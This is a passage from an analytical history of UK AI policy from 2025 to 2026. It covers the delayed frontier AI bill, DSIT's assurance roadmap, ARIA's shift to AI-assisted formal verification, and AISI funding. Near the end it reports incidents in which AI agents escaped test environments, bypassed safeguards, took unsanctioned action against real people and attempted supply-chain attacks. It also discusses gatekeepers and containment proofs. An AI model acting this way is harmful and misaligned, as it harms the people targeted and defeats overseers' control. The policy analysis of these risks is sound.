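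A dispute over copyright could explain why a narrow bill was widened and delayed, but not why the 2026 King's Speech contained neither version, or why ministers could not have gone ahead with the frontier rules separately.

Concern about growth is another possible reason for dropping the bill. GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* quoted an unnamed technology leader who suspected, after the 2024 King's Speech, that ministers had not wanted to "upset their growth narrative". It also suggested that the limit on how many bills a department can introduce each session might be the reason. Kyle had argued in July 2024 that the bill would help growth by ending uncertainty for developers and giving businesses more confidence. Growth remained the department's priority under Kendall, who described her aims as "completely in alignment" with his. If ministers dropped the bill for the sake of growth,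 they must have changed their minds about whether regulation would help it.

The 2026 programme suggests such a change. It included a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies test products, including AI, under temporarily relaxed rules. DLA Piper concluded in *UK* (2026) that the government had chosen to include AI in reforms of particular sectors rather than introduce a separate AI law.

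Kendall's ministers emphasised existing regulators. In a written answer after December 2025, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Regulation*, the government said that regulators should supervise the "vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use. For example, a medical regulator would supervise a diagnostic tool in a hospital, but not the general model the tool might depend on.

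A preference for existing regulators doesn't explain why ministers stopped promising a law for frontier AI. That preference was a reason not to write one law for all AI, which Labour had never promised. In January 2025 the government expressed confidence in existing regulators and promised binding rules for frontier developers in the same response to MPs. It saw the two as compatible because the regulators would deal with uses of AI and the new law would deal with the most powerful models.

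American pressure is the best-supported explanation for the delay in early 2025, although it rests on anonymous sources. The evidence that copyright caused the later postponement is weaker, and ministers gave no specific reason for leaving the bill out in 2026. Neither explanation concerns the state of the science. If a minister had said that the government was waiting for ARIA's research to mature, the delay would have been evidence that it planned to require proof.

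## 2025 to mid-2026: the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the assurance roadmap

While the frontier AI bill was delayed, DSIT published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025 and the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* that September. It could have used either one to connect formal guarantees with regulation. Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, wrote the Action Plan, and Kyle presented it to the UK Parliament on 13 January. The roadmap was about the firms that check AI systems for other companies.

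Kyle publicly mentioned Clifford's connection with ARIA in the opening sentence of his written statement, the UK government's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025).

### Clifford's recommendations

Clifford made 50 recommendations, most of them about data centres, skills, the use of AI in public services and support for British AI companies. DSIT published the plan as an independent report, so a recommendation became government policy only if ministers accepted it.

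The AI Opportunities Action Plan mentions ARIA once, in recommendation 3. It recommends that the government appoint programme directors to decide which projects can use the state's AI supercomputers, and suggests DARPA or ARIA as a model because both agencies can act quickly and independently. The plan cites ARIA for how it makes decisions, not for its research, and doesn't mention Safeguarded AI or formal methods.

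Clifford chaired ARIA, which had launched Safeguarded AI nine months earlier, so he must have known about formal methods. Their omission from his plan is therefore more informative than most omissions, but it has ordinary explanations. Kyle had asked him about growth, computing power and talent, the programme had few results to report, and he would have invited criticism by using a government commission to promote his own agency's project. Clifford apparently saw no need for this plan to prepare for formal guarantees, though he may have had a different view of what developers should have to supply in ten years' time.

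In Recommendation 23, Clifford wanted AISI to expand its research on evaluating models, "foundational safety" and society's resilience to AI. He did not define foundational safety, which could include formal methods. He also thought it essential that the government quickly clarify how it would regulate frontier models.

Clifford said that one of the rules' top priorities should be to preserve the trust and collaboration that AISI had built up, but he did not say what the rules should require. A government demand for proofs that no frontier developer could supply would have put this voluntary cooperation at risk. His priority was therefore a reason not to demand such proofs in the near future, though he did not draw that conclusion himself.

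In recommendation 29 he asked the government to invest significantly in new assurance tools, partly by expanding a grant programme at AISI. He also wanted government-backed tools to assess whether AI systems "perform as claimed and work as intended". Such tools can show a buyer whether a supplier's claim is true, but the supplier still decides what to claim. If a company claims that its grid controller keeps the frequency within limits 99 per cent of the time, a tool might confirm this, but the frequency could still be outside the limits for about 88 hours a year.

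Let q be the controller's actual failure rate, c the rate its supplier claims, and s the highest rate the public would accept:

The tool checks whether q ≤ c. Safety requires q ≤ s.

Passing the check ensures safety only if the limit a company claims to meet is at least as strict as the limit needed for safety, and recommendation 29 does not call for anyone to set that safety limit. A company could use formal verification to support a precise enough claim, so the technique could have qualified as one of the new tools. But to require a formal guarantee, the government would have to set the safety limit or appoint someone to set it.

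In recommendation 43, Clifford also urged the government to use the terms of its AI contracts to set standards, requirements and best practice, as the Ministry of Defence had once done with formal methods. His example of best practice was performance evaluations.

### What ministers accepted

The government's response, published the same day, agreed to recommendations 3, 23, 29 and 43. On recommendation 3, DSIT promised plans for allocating computing power but did not mention ARIA. On recommendation 43, it promised in a single sentence to "procure smartly", without saying what its contracts would require.

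Clifford had asked for clarity in recommendation 23. DSIT's reply went further, promising the consultation on frontier legislation that it apparently never launched. DSIT said the law would protect people from "critical risks" posed by the next generation of the most powerful models and help to "kickstart growth". This wording describes the harm that ministers wanted to prevent but does not specify what evidence a developer would have to produce.

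DSIT agreed to recommendation 29 as a whole. It said it would seek more money for AISI's grants, continue its existing work on assurance and look for other ways to expand the domestic market for AI safety, but it made no specific promise to build the government-backed tools. It also did not connect assurance tools with the proposed law, although it dealt with both in the same table, under a heading about regulation, safety and assurance. Saying that developers could use the new tools to comply with the new law would have been the beginning of a compliance standard.

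AISI chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications for its small grant programme and gave each a seed grant of up to £200,000, so the total was at most £4 million. The grants funded research on protecting critical infrastructure and other systems that society depends on as organisations begin to use AI in them. Research on verifying a grid controller would have fit that description, but so would many projects that involved no mathematics.

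### One year later

In January 2026 the government reported in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* that it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. AISI had received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, employed more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models.

In its update, the government did not mention the frontier legislation it had promised in reply to recommendation 23. This omission is weak evidence that ministers had abandoned the legislation, because the update focused on achievements and referred readers to an online dashboard for details. But the original timetable had been spring 2025, and if the government still expected to legislate soon, it had a reason to say so.

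The regulatory work that the government did describe would mostly make it easier to bring AI products to market. It had asked for evidence on an AI Growth Lab, which would supervise the use of products that existing regulation holds back. This resembles Clifford's suggestion that, if regulators proved too cautious, the government could empower a central body to issue pilot licences that override the rules of a particular sector.

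The update also mentions ARIA as a partner in the Encode Fellowship, which a government unit had expanded to attract AI talent. The government was evidently happy to publicise ARIA's work when it had contributed to it. The update does not mention Safeguarded AI, which the government had not chosen and did not run.

### The market for assurance

DSIT published the assurance roadmap on 3 September 2025, with a foreword by the junior minister Feryal Clark. The department repeated the government's earlier figures for the British assurance market (524 firms and £1.01 billion in 2024) and projected that the market's contribution to the economy could rise to £18.8 billion by 2035.

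To reach that figure, the market would have to grow by about 30 per cent a year for 11 years:

1.01 × 1.30¹¹ ≈ 18

DSIT made the projection conditional on removing barriers to AI adoption, not on a law requiring companies to buy assurance. It expected demand to come mainly from businesses that wanted to use AI but needed some reassurance first. The projection measures the economic value of assurance rather than its effect on safety, so firms could reach the same total by selling bias audits and document reviews, without producing any formal proofs.

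Independent assurance firms made up a fairly small part of this market, and DSIT was worried about their quality. Some certificates of competence in AI assurance already existed, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, issued them, so customers had no easy way to judge an assurer's quality. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

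### Three ways to judge an assurer

DSIT compared three ways of raising quality.

| Route | Who or what would receive recognition | Main obstacles DSIT identified |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual with the right skills | No agreed list of skills, and few suitable courses |
| Process certification | A method of assurance, such as a bias audit | Slow and costly; standards new and little used; services often tailored to the client |
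| Accreditation | A firm competent to carry out assurance | Few suitable standards, and too many kinds of service for one set of requirements |

DSIT chose to begin with individuals. Process certification and accreditation both depend on technical standards, and DSIT thought the market was not mature enough for either to realise its potential. It cited the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, as a warning about process certification. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

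Process certification would have come closest to a standard for formal verification. A certificate could have specified, for example, which proof checkers an assurer may use and what evidence it must collect about the world model. DSIT's main objection was that certifying a process could suggest a consensus that did not exist, which would make it harder for firms to update their methods as practice improved. This objection applies strongly to a certificate for formal verification. Researchers still disagreed about what a proof about an advanced AI system should cover, so a certificate issued in 2025 might have committed firms to the wrong method.

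DSIT did not think Britain was ready for a regulated profession either. It planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to add certification or registration later, perhaps beginning with auditors. Its model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which had developed professional standards for another young industry.

DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute had studied the skills that AI auditors need. These included knowledge of risks, regulation, ethics and particular sectors, and the ability to judge a system's wider effects on society. Auditors in technical roles would also need a deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. To assess a formal guarantee, an auditor would need to be able to judge a specification or a world model. DSIT's summary did not list that ability, though the framework could include it.

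### Certifying the assurer or the product

DSIT said of the roadmap that "certification of AI products is beyond the scope of this work." All three routes are ways of judging people, methods or firms, and none of them determines how safe an AI system has to be.

Vehicle inspections involve the same distinction. The state can license garages to inspect cars, and it can separately set how worn a tyre may be before a car fails. If it only licensed garages, every driver would receive an honest report on their tyres, but drivers with bald tyres could still use the road.

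A certified auditor might find strong evidence that one grid controller will let the frequency leave its permitted range about once in a thousand years, and that another will do so about once in ten. Her job would be to report both figures accurately. Nothing in the roadmap would prevent an operator from installing the worse controller, because DSIT did not propose a maximum failure rate.

A formal guarantee is a statement about a product, so a requirement to supply one belongs in product certification, a licence condition or a legal duty. DSIT left out product certification, the part of an assurance policy in which it could have required proof.

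DSIT left open the possibility of product certification, adding that its approach would complement it "should a regime emerge". A future government could create such a regime and then ask certified auditors to check formal guarantees, test results or both. But DSIT did not say who would create it or when, and the roadmap gave developers no reason in September 2025 to start designing systems whose safety could be formally proved.

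### Verification without proof

The CDEI and DSIT had named formal verification in most of their earlier lists of assurance techniques. DSIT did not mention it in the roadmap, nor did it refer to formal methods or mathematical proof by any other name. Its example techniques were risk assessment, bias audit and performance testing.

As with the November 2024 report, DSIT may have omitted the technique only because it was writing about a market. It did not withdraw its earlier guidance or criticise the technique.

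The roadmap and the government's progress update four months later both use the word "verification", but neither passage is evidence of interest in formal verification. In the roadmap, DSIT wrote that outside firms enable "independent verification" of whether a system is trustworthy. By this it meant a check by somebody other than the developer, for example by running tests, reading documents or interviewing staff. The update referred to global standards for "testing, verification and validation", a common engineering phrase that covers many ways of checking a product.

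DSIT's discussion of access to information is more relevant. DSIT said that assurers may need a system's requirements, inputs and outputs, algorithm and parameters, oversight arrangements and documentation. For some services, they would need full access to the system's inner workings. Someone trying to prove a property of a neural network needs most of these things, but companies were reluctant to share them because they feared exposing commercial secrets. Solving this problem for auditors would also help verifiers, although DSIT's list does not include a world model.

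### The fund and the Centre for AI Measurement

DSIT also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications due in spring 2026. An earlier DSIT competition for ways to audit bias had awarded just over £500,000. ARIA had planned to spend more than five times the new fund's value on Safeguarded AI alone.

The fund is the part of the roadmap closest to the concerns behind Safeguarded AI. DSIT wrote that AI able to match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks looked "increasingly likely to emerge in the near future", and that it would bring new risks. Companies had little commercial reason to invest in ways of checking such systems, so the state would pay for "innovative and novel" methods. This wording could include formal methods. *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), DSIT's accompanying written statement, describes a more commercial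 purpose, in which the fund would concentrate on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy and "future-proof the market".

The largest known commitment connected with the fund was a four-year contract with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national institute for measurement science, starting in April 2026. DSIT awarded the contract without a competition, for £10.5 million before VAT, according to its contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). The centre would research good practice in evaluating AI, particularly highly capable systems, and help companies develop and check new assurance products.

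It is unclear how much this left for other projects. NPL called the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes it as part of the £11 million. If the whole contract came out of the fund, it took about 95 per cent of the money before applications opened, leaving roughly £500,000. However, the government listed the fund and the centre separately in its January update and was still promising a first round that spring, so it may have paid for the centre from another budget.

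The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an AI policy database entry that an analyst last updated on 28 July, lists the fund as active and says it will support research, pilot projects and prototypes. It mentions neither a call for applications nor any awards. But the entry is a poor guide to what had happened by that summer, because it gives the fund's starting year as 2023, two years before DSIT announced it. DSIT may have opened a call that the analyst missed. Without the text of a call, nobody can tell whether it invited work on formal methods. ARIA's own 2026 call, by contrast, explicitly asked teams to build security-critical software using formal methods and AI.

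NPL's measurement work could help people who want formal guarantees, even if the centre never produces a proof. If NPL tested a diagnostic tool on 10,000 scans, chosen at random from those that hospitals take, and found 200 errors, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate on scans like these is between about 1.7 and 2.3 per cent. The result would not cover a new type of scanner or a different group of patients. A formal guarantee might cover them, but only if its model of scanners and patients is accurate, which engineers would check with measurements like NPL's.

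NPL said in *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* that it wanted to improve how AI systems are "tested, evaluated, validated, verified and monitored". Formal verification could fit under "verified". DSIT did not mention formal verification in the contract notice, so NPL appears to have been free to decide whether to include it.

### The consortium

DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium on 9 June 2026, nine months after announcing it. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported that DSIT's partner was BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, and that the aims were to build trust in AI and help the economy grow. BCS, which chairs the consortium, had already called for the registration of AI assurance professionals, and DSIT had cited that call in the roadmap as evidence of demand.

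The consortium has three tasks for its first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a list of the information that assurers need from their clients. If it keeps to this timetable, it will finish them in about June 2027 and only then move on to professional certification. Any government that wanted certified professionals to check formal guarantees would therefore have to wait until at least the second half of 2027, and probably longer.

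The trade body techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group. Its *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) described assurance as "not a compliance checkbox" but the active work of finding out whether AI systems behave safely, fairly and as intended. This industry partner's view does not bind ministers, but it suggests that the companies advising the consortium did not expect to be preparing a test they would legally have to pass.

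### Preparation for regulation, or growth policy?

Parts of DSIT's roadmap support the view that it was preparing for regulation. DSIT allowed for a future product certification system, commissioned research on how British assurance might interact with the European Union's AI Act, and promised to "explore levers" for putting its future information-sharing guidelines into practice. Voluntary guidelines need no levers if companies follow them willingly, so DSIT was at least considering some form of pressure.

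The research on the AI Act has a simpler commercial explanation, since British assurers might want to sell their services in Europe. The remark about levers is harder to dismiss. Companies often refuse to give assurers the access they need, and the obvious remedy is to require it by law or in government contracts. A legal right of access would resemble Kyle's plans for frontier developers. If the roadmap was groundwork for a law, that law would more likely have given assurers access to AI systems than required developers to prove anything about them.

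The case for reading the roadmap as growth policy rests on its stated purpose, its choices and what followed. Clark's foreword presents assurance as a way to increase confidence in AI and drive growth. When DSIT chose among the three routes, it asked which would do most for the quality and growth of the market. Clark's successor, Kanishka Narayan, said when announcing the Centre for AI Measurement that trusted tools would let businesses use AI with confidence and would speed up its adoption. The purpose stayed the same after Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary, so it is less likely to have been one minister's choice of words.

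DSIT's previous report, published in November 2024, repeated the promise of binding rules for frontier developers, but the roadmap ten months later did not mention the promised law. This omission also suggests that DSIT was not building an assurance profession to enforce that law, since the roadmap would have been a natural place to tell future assurers what they would be enforcing.

The roadmap is good evidence about DSIT's plans for the wider assurance market but weaker evidence about its plans for the few frontier companies. DSIT noted in the roadmap that AISI already studied the security risks of advanced AI and the evaluations that developers carry out, whereas the new policy was for everyone who makes, sells or uses AI. Officials might have left the question of evidence from frontier developers to AISI.

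The two readings can both be partly right, because a trained profession would be useful to a regulator whatever the reason for creating it. Demand for evidence can also come from outside government. According to techUK, investors were already asking for assurance evidence before investing, insurers were considering it when deciding what to cover, and buyers were beginning to write AI governance into contracts. An insurer could ask for a formal guarantee for a grid controller even if the government didn't require one.

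## November 2025 to mid-2026: the research programme changes direction

While DSIT was building a market for assurance, ARIA changed the purpose of Safeguarded AI. ARIA had originally meant the programme to end with an AI system running part of a power grid, or something similar, behind a gatekeeper and with a proved limit on the risk of failure. Between November 2025 and May 2026, it cancelled the two funding rounds that would have paid for training and deploying such a system. It decided instead to use AI to prove that software is secure.

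### The phases ARIA dropped

ARIA first cancelled the £18 million machine-learning award, which would have funded one team from the beginning of 2026 until the programme ended in late 2027. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said he had stopped the selection close to the application deadline. He already thought it more likely than not that no team would succeed. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI capabilities, were consistent with this. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon, without a dedicated team. He was judging how to spend the money, and did not claim that anyone had shown the guarantees to be impossible.

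The applications work lasted a little longer. Teams already gathering requirements and drafting models could finish their projects, and a few might receive extensions. But according to ARIA's programme page, the planned second phase, for "cyber-physical" systems in which software controls physical equipment, did not go ahead.

ARIA gave a more political reason for this cancellation. It had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. Rapid progress had since ended its hope that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper gives much less protection if people can get the same dangerous capabilities elsewhere.

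Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch, replaced him as programme director and published a second version of the thesis in May 2026.

### The two theses compared

| | Dalrymple, 2024 | Ammann, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Show that a gatekeeper can make AI safe and valuable in a critical physical operation | Use AI to make formal verification faster and extend it to larger and more varied systems |
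| Technical areas | Tools, machine learning, applications | Tools, applications |
| First applications | A field such as electricity grids, supply chains or clinical trials | Cybersecurity, with physical systems to follow |
| The £18 million | Machine learning | Tools |
| Route to wider safety | International agreement to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees | Software and infrastructure that can better withstand attacks and errors |

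The total budget remained £59 million. The biggest change is in the last row. Ammann writes that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", but the thesis gives no evidence for this. She also drops the game-theoretic model that Dalrymple used to argue that rival developers might accept restraint.

Ammann still hopes to influence regulation. She wants to change what people working on governance and standards believe is achievable, and to enable organisations to rely on each other's proofs, such as when a regulator accepts a vendor's safety case. The regulator would need good reason to believe that the proof applied to the version of the product on sale. The vendor might also need a way to let outsiders check the proof without revealing commercial secrets. She treats both as problems for further research. In her example the regulator accepts a proof, which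 is a weaker commitment than requiring one.

### From faster coding to cheaper proof

Ammann begins by arguing that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while people's ability to check software has not kept pace. Her example is Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model that rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. The example supports her general point but not the exact comparison, because she does not report how long the model took.

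Attackers benefit from the same progress. In its May 2026 call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated 14 of them high severity. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws, but they have to fix every flaw because an attacker may need only one. Each repair takes time to install. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws before anyone attacks.

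The obstacle has been cost. Engineers took about 27 person-years to verify seL4, the 9,300-line core of an operating system. At the same rate, verifying the bioinformatics toolkit would take about 46 person-years:

16,000 ÷ 9,300 × 27 ≈ 46

This comparison is rough, because how hard a proof is depends on the program and the property being proved. But it shows why hiring more specialists could not keep up with code that AI writes.

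ARIA expects AI to do most of the search for proofs and a small trusted program to check each one, as in the gatekeeper design.

ARIA's main numerical evidence is a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. Researchers gave general-purpose AI models a specification and asked for code with a proof that the code met it. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus/Rust and 27 per cent in Lean, which are all languages for writing verified programs.

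These are impressive results for a technique that used to need specialists, but a large system needs many successes at once. Suppose that a program has 20 parts and that a model has an independent 82 per cent chance of verifying each. The chance that it verifies all 20 without help is about 2 per cent:

0.82²⁰ ≈ 0.02

The checker would reject the failed attempts, so engineers would lose time but would not mistake unproved code for proved code. But the checker cannot catch a bad specification, and the researchers supplied the specifications in the benchmark. Ammann acknowledges in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting the specification and its assumptions right for real systems "remains genuinely hard".

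She also describes a more realistic demonstration from early 2026, in which a team at the Lean FRO used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The team proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original:

For every file x: decompress(compress(x)) = x

This property covers only data that the program compressed itself, so it does not establish how the program handles a malformed file from an attacker. The proof also applies only to the new Lean version, not the older code that most computers still run.

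ARIA cites HACMS, a programme that DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017, as evidence that verified software survives real attacks. Its researchers built verified flight-control software for vehicles including a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive when Dalrymple gave his interview. HACMS predates the AI tools that ARIA is counting on, so it is better evidence for the value of verified software than for the claim that AI will make it cheap to produce.

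### Why ARIA began with cybersecurity

A proof that software can resist attack often needs only a model of the computer, unlike a proof about a power grid. ARIA limits its claim to what it calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks made by sending data to a machine. It argues that engineers can in principle describe every way such an attack could reach the system.

One of its suggested projects is control software for a private network that connects a company's devices over the internet. The main requirement could be written as:

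At every time t, for all devices d and e: if d can reach e, then the access policy at time t allows it

Engineers would have to prove that this stays true when a device joins the network, changes its encryption key or loses its permission. They would still assume that the underlying encryption works and that the company has identified each device correctly. Both assumptions are substantial, but they are far easier to examine than a model of how millions of people will react to a chatbot.

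The restriction to pure cyber also excludes deception of staff, badly configured systems and compromised suppliers. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. Because a proof may rest on an incomplete specification, ARIA planned to pay an independent team to attack every system. In each eight-week cycle, developers would build and verify for six weeks, the team would attack for one week, and everyone would review the results in the last week. ARIA requires developers to publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect them.

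ARIA offered £20 million in the May call and later backed eight projects with £22 million, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The projects were due to start on 1 September 2026 and finish by the end of November 2027, so they had produced no results by mid-2026. Other people had produced the benchmark, HACMS and the zlib proof.

The older projects' progress was more preparatory. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the process. By August 2026, ARIA listed 15 of its 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed. The active ones included a University of Oxford project on formally certifying AI agents "in the world", so ARIA had not abandoned the original research question. But its programme page still reported no gatekeeper being used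 in an organisation's real operations.

### Did the change bring a legal requirement closer?

The new direction fits how governments already regulate security. A standard can require a network gateway to refuse connections from unauthorised devices, and a supplier can offer a proof that its gateway does so. Certification schemes such as the Common Criteria already assess security products, and a public buyer could write the requirement into a contract. If ARIA's teams made such proofs much cheaper, that would remove one of the main objections to asking for them.

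A rule of this kind could also apply to frontier developers. ARIA invited projects on the software that runs AI models, including proofs that a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay confidential and that one customer's data does not leak to another. The government could require these proofs without having to define what counts as a safe chatbot answer, but they would not show that the model was safe to release.

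But the change also removed a source of evidence that a regulator would have wanted before requiring guarantees about behaviour in the physical world. A working grid controller would have shown whether experts could agree on a model of the grid, how often the grid behaved differently from the model, and whether an operator could afford to keep the proof up to date. Proofs about firewalls cannot provide this evidence. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, and is considering another funding call in 2027, but the programme is due to end that year.

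The lost demonstration was the programme's most concrete attempt to show that the general method worked outside a computer, though it would not have given the frontier AI bill a test for general-purpose models. On balance, ARIA made a proof requirement more plausible for secure software and less plausible for the release of frontier models. Even for software, a rule made in mid-2026 would have been early. In her letter, Ammann described formal methods as "a specialist's instrument" that had not become an industry standard.

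### Who decided

In ARIA's account, only its own staff took part in the machine-learning decision. Dalrymple mentioned his doubts to Ammann and to Ant, the agency's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and Ilan Gur, then chief executive, agreed in a later call. Neither the interview nor Ammann's thesis mentions a minister or DSIT.

There is no evidence that ministers influenced ARIA's move towards cybersecurity or commented on it publicly. ARIA's own reasons are enough to explain the change, and the arrival of a chief executive who had led HACMS is a more direct possible influence than a minister's speech. The move did match ministers' priorities, since Kyle had renamed AISI to emphasise security nine months before the interview. Ministers and ARIA could also have discussed it privately without leaving a public trace, because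 ARIA is exempt from freedom of information requests.

The change is therefore weak evidence of what ministers wanted from developers. If they had been counting on Safeguarded AI to prepare a legal test, they had a reason to ask publicly what would replace the cancelled demonstration. Their silence may mean they were not counting on it, but they may equally have kept quiet because they had promised not to interfere.

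### The Alignment Project

Ammann's plan relies on AI agents to do much of the work, and she lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". The plan leaves alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, mostly to other researchers. The government has its own alignment programme, led by AISI.

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. For comparison, Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work the year before. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported that the Alignment Project offered grants of up to £1 million, £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon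 Web Services, and possible investment for start-ups.

By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million, over twice the size of DSIT's assurance innovation fund. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) also lists backers including Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, Canadian and Australian public bodies, UK Research and Innovation, and ARIA. The £27 million is not all British public money, and DSIT did not break down the other contributions.

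Ministers were much more visible here than they had been with Safeguarded AI. At the launch, Kyle said alignment was about "making systems behave as we want them to" (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Leads the Way with £15m AI Alignment Project*). David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan announced the new money in February. Narayan called lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to using AI and said alignment research "tackles this head-on". The ministers did not mention formal guarantees in these statements or suggest that developers would have to use the results.

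UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two broad goals: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. A gatekeeper would serve the first goal, but so could monitoring software that offers no proof. The project's advisers include Yoshua Bengio, the scientific director of Safeguarded AI, and Shafi Goldwasser, a computer scientist whose work on AI models that prove their own answers correct is on Ammann's reading list. Researchers who wanted to work on formal guarantees would therefore have found informed people on the advisory board.

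AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It describes the funded projects by field, including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, but does not say how many aim at formal guarantees. A mathematics grant might support a proof about an AI system, or a theory of how models learn that guarantees nothing about any particular model. The published goals do show that AISI, which ministers control far more closely than ARIA, let researchers choose their method when it could have asked for proof.

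## September to December 2026: incidents, standards and a different kind of verification

While the AI Security Institute (AISI) was funding long-term alignment research, AI agents began causing real incidents. They broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. One incident happened at AISI during a routine test of hacking skills, when agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI disclosed this in a post listed in its *Updates on AISI's work*. It then investigated why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software that the target trusts. On 28 September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks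 in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

When Kyle renamed AISI in February 2025, all his examples of serious risk involved people misusing AI. By the autumn of 2026 ministers were also worried about systems that exceed their instructions, which is the kind of failure ARIA's gatekeeper was designed to stop. A requirement for containing an agent can also be fairly easy to write. If A is the list of computers that the agent may contact during a test, the requirement is:

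For every connection c that the agent can open: destination(c) is in A

Engineers could try to prove this about the software that controls the test network. The proof would not help if somebody put the wrong computer on the list, or if an approved computer passed messages on. Still, ministers now had a practical reason to care about formal guarantees, and ARIA had just funded work on containing agents.

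### Burnham's ministers and the September statements

Andy Burnham's government divided up DSIT's work. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government, made the October announcements on AI with the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister under Kendall, became Minister for Artificial Intelligence with a seat at the cabinet table. A new AI Taskforce reported directly to the Prime Minister. Its chair was Lord Vallance, who had told the Lords in November 2024 that the government would place binding requirements on a handful of companies.

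Narayan now spoke with more authority than in his written answers of 2025. According to his later statement, he told the Commons on 7 September that frontier AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, though it could not commit ministers to legislate.

In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, Burnham committed Britain to working towards principles and standards that ensure the most capable systems are developed "securely and with appropriate transparency", according to the summary in the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). A standard for secure development could require formally verified software, or only tighter control over who can copy a model.

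### AISI's access to new models

Events in September also showed how little the government could demand from developers. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at the start of the month without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* then cited Politico reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep further new models from AISI until American authorities had examined them. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1. However, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

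By 12 October Narayan had announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that testing would continue, but said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI still depended on voluntary agreements and had no legal power to make companies share their models.

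The bill that Kyle promised in 2024 might have given AISI that power. Without that power, a demand for formal guarantees would have been hard to enforce, because anyone checking a proof about a model needs to know which model it describes and usually needs access to the model's inner workings.

The dispute also weakened one argument against legal requirements. In the AI Opportunities Action Plan, Clifford had wanted regulation to preserve the trust between AISI and the companies. If voluntary cooperation could fail because of a request from Washington, ministers had less to lose by replacing it with a legal duty. This supports requiring access more strongly than requiring proof, since companies already knew how to provide access.

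### Narayan's announcements on 12 October

Narayan gave a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October and made a written statement to Parliament the same day. In the speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he compared the government's task with the creation of the factory inspectorate in 1833. Earlier laws to protect children working in mills had achieved little, he said, because the state could not enforce them. The government then appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills.

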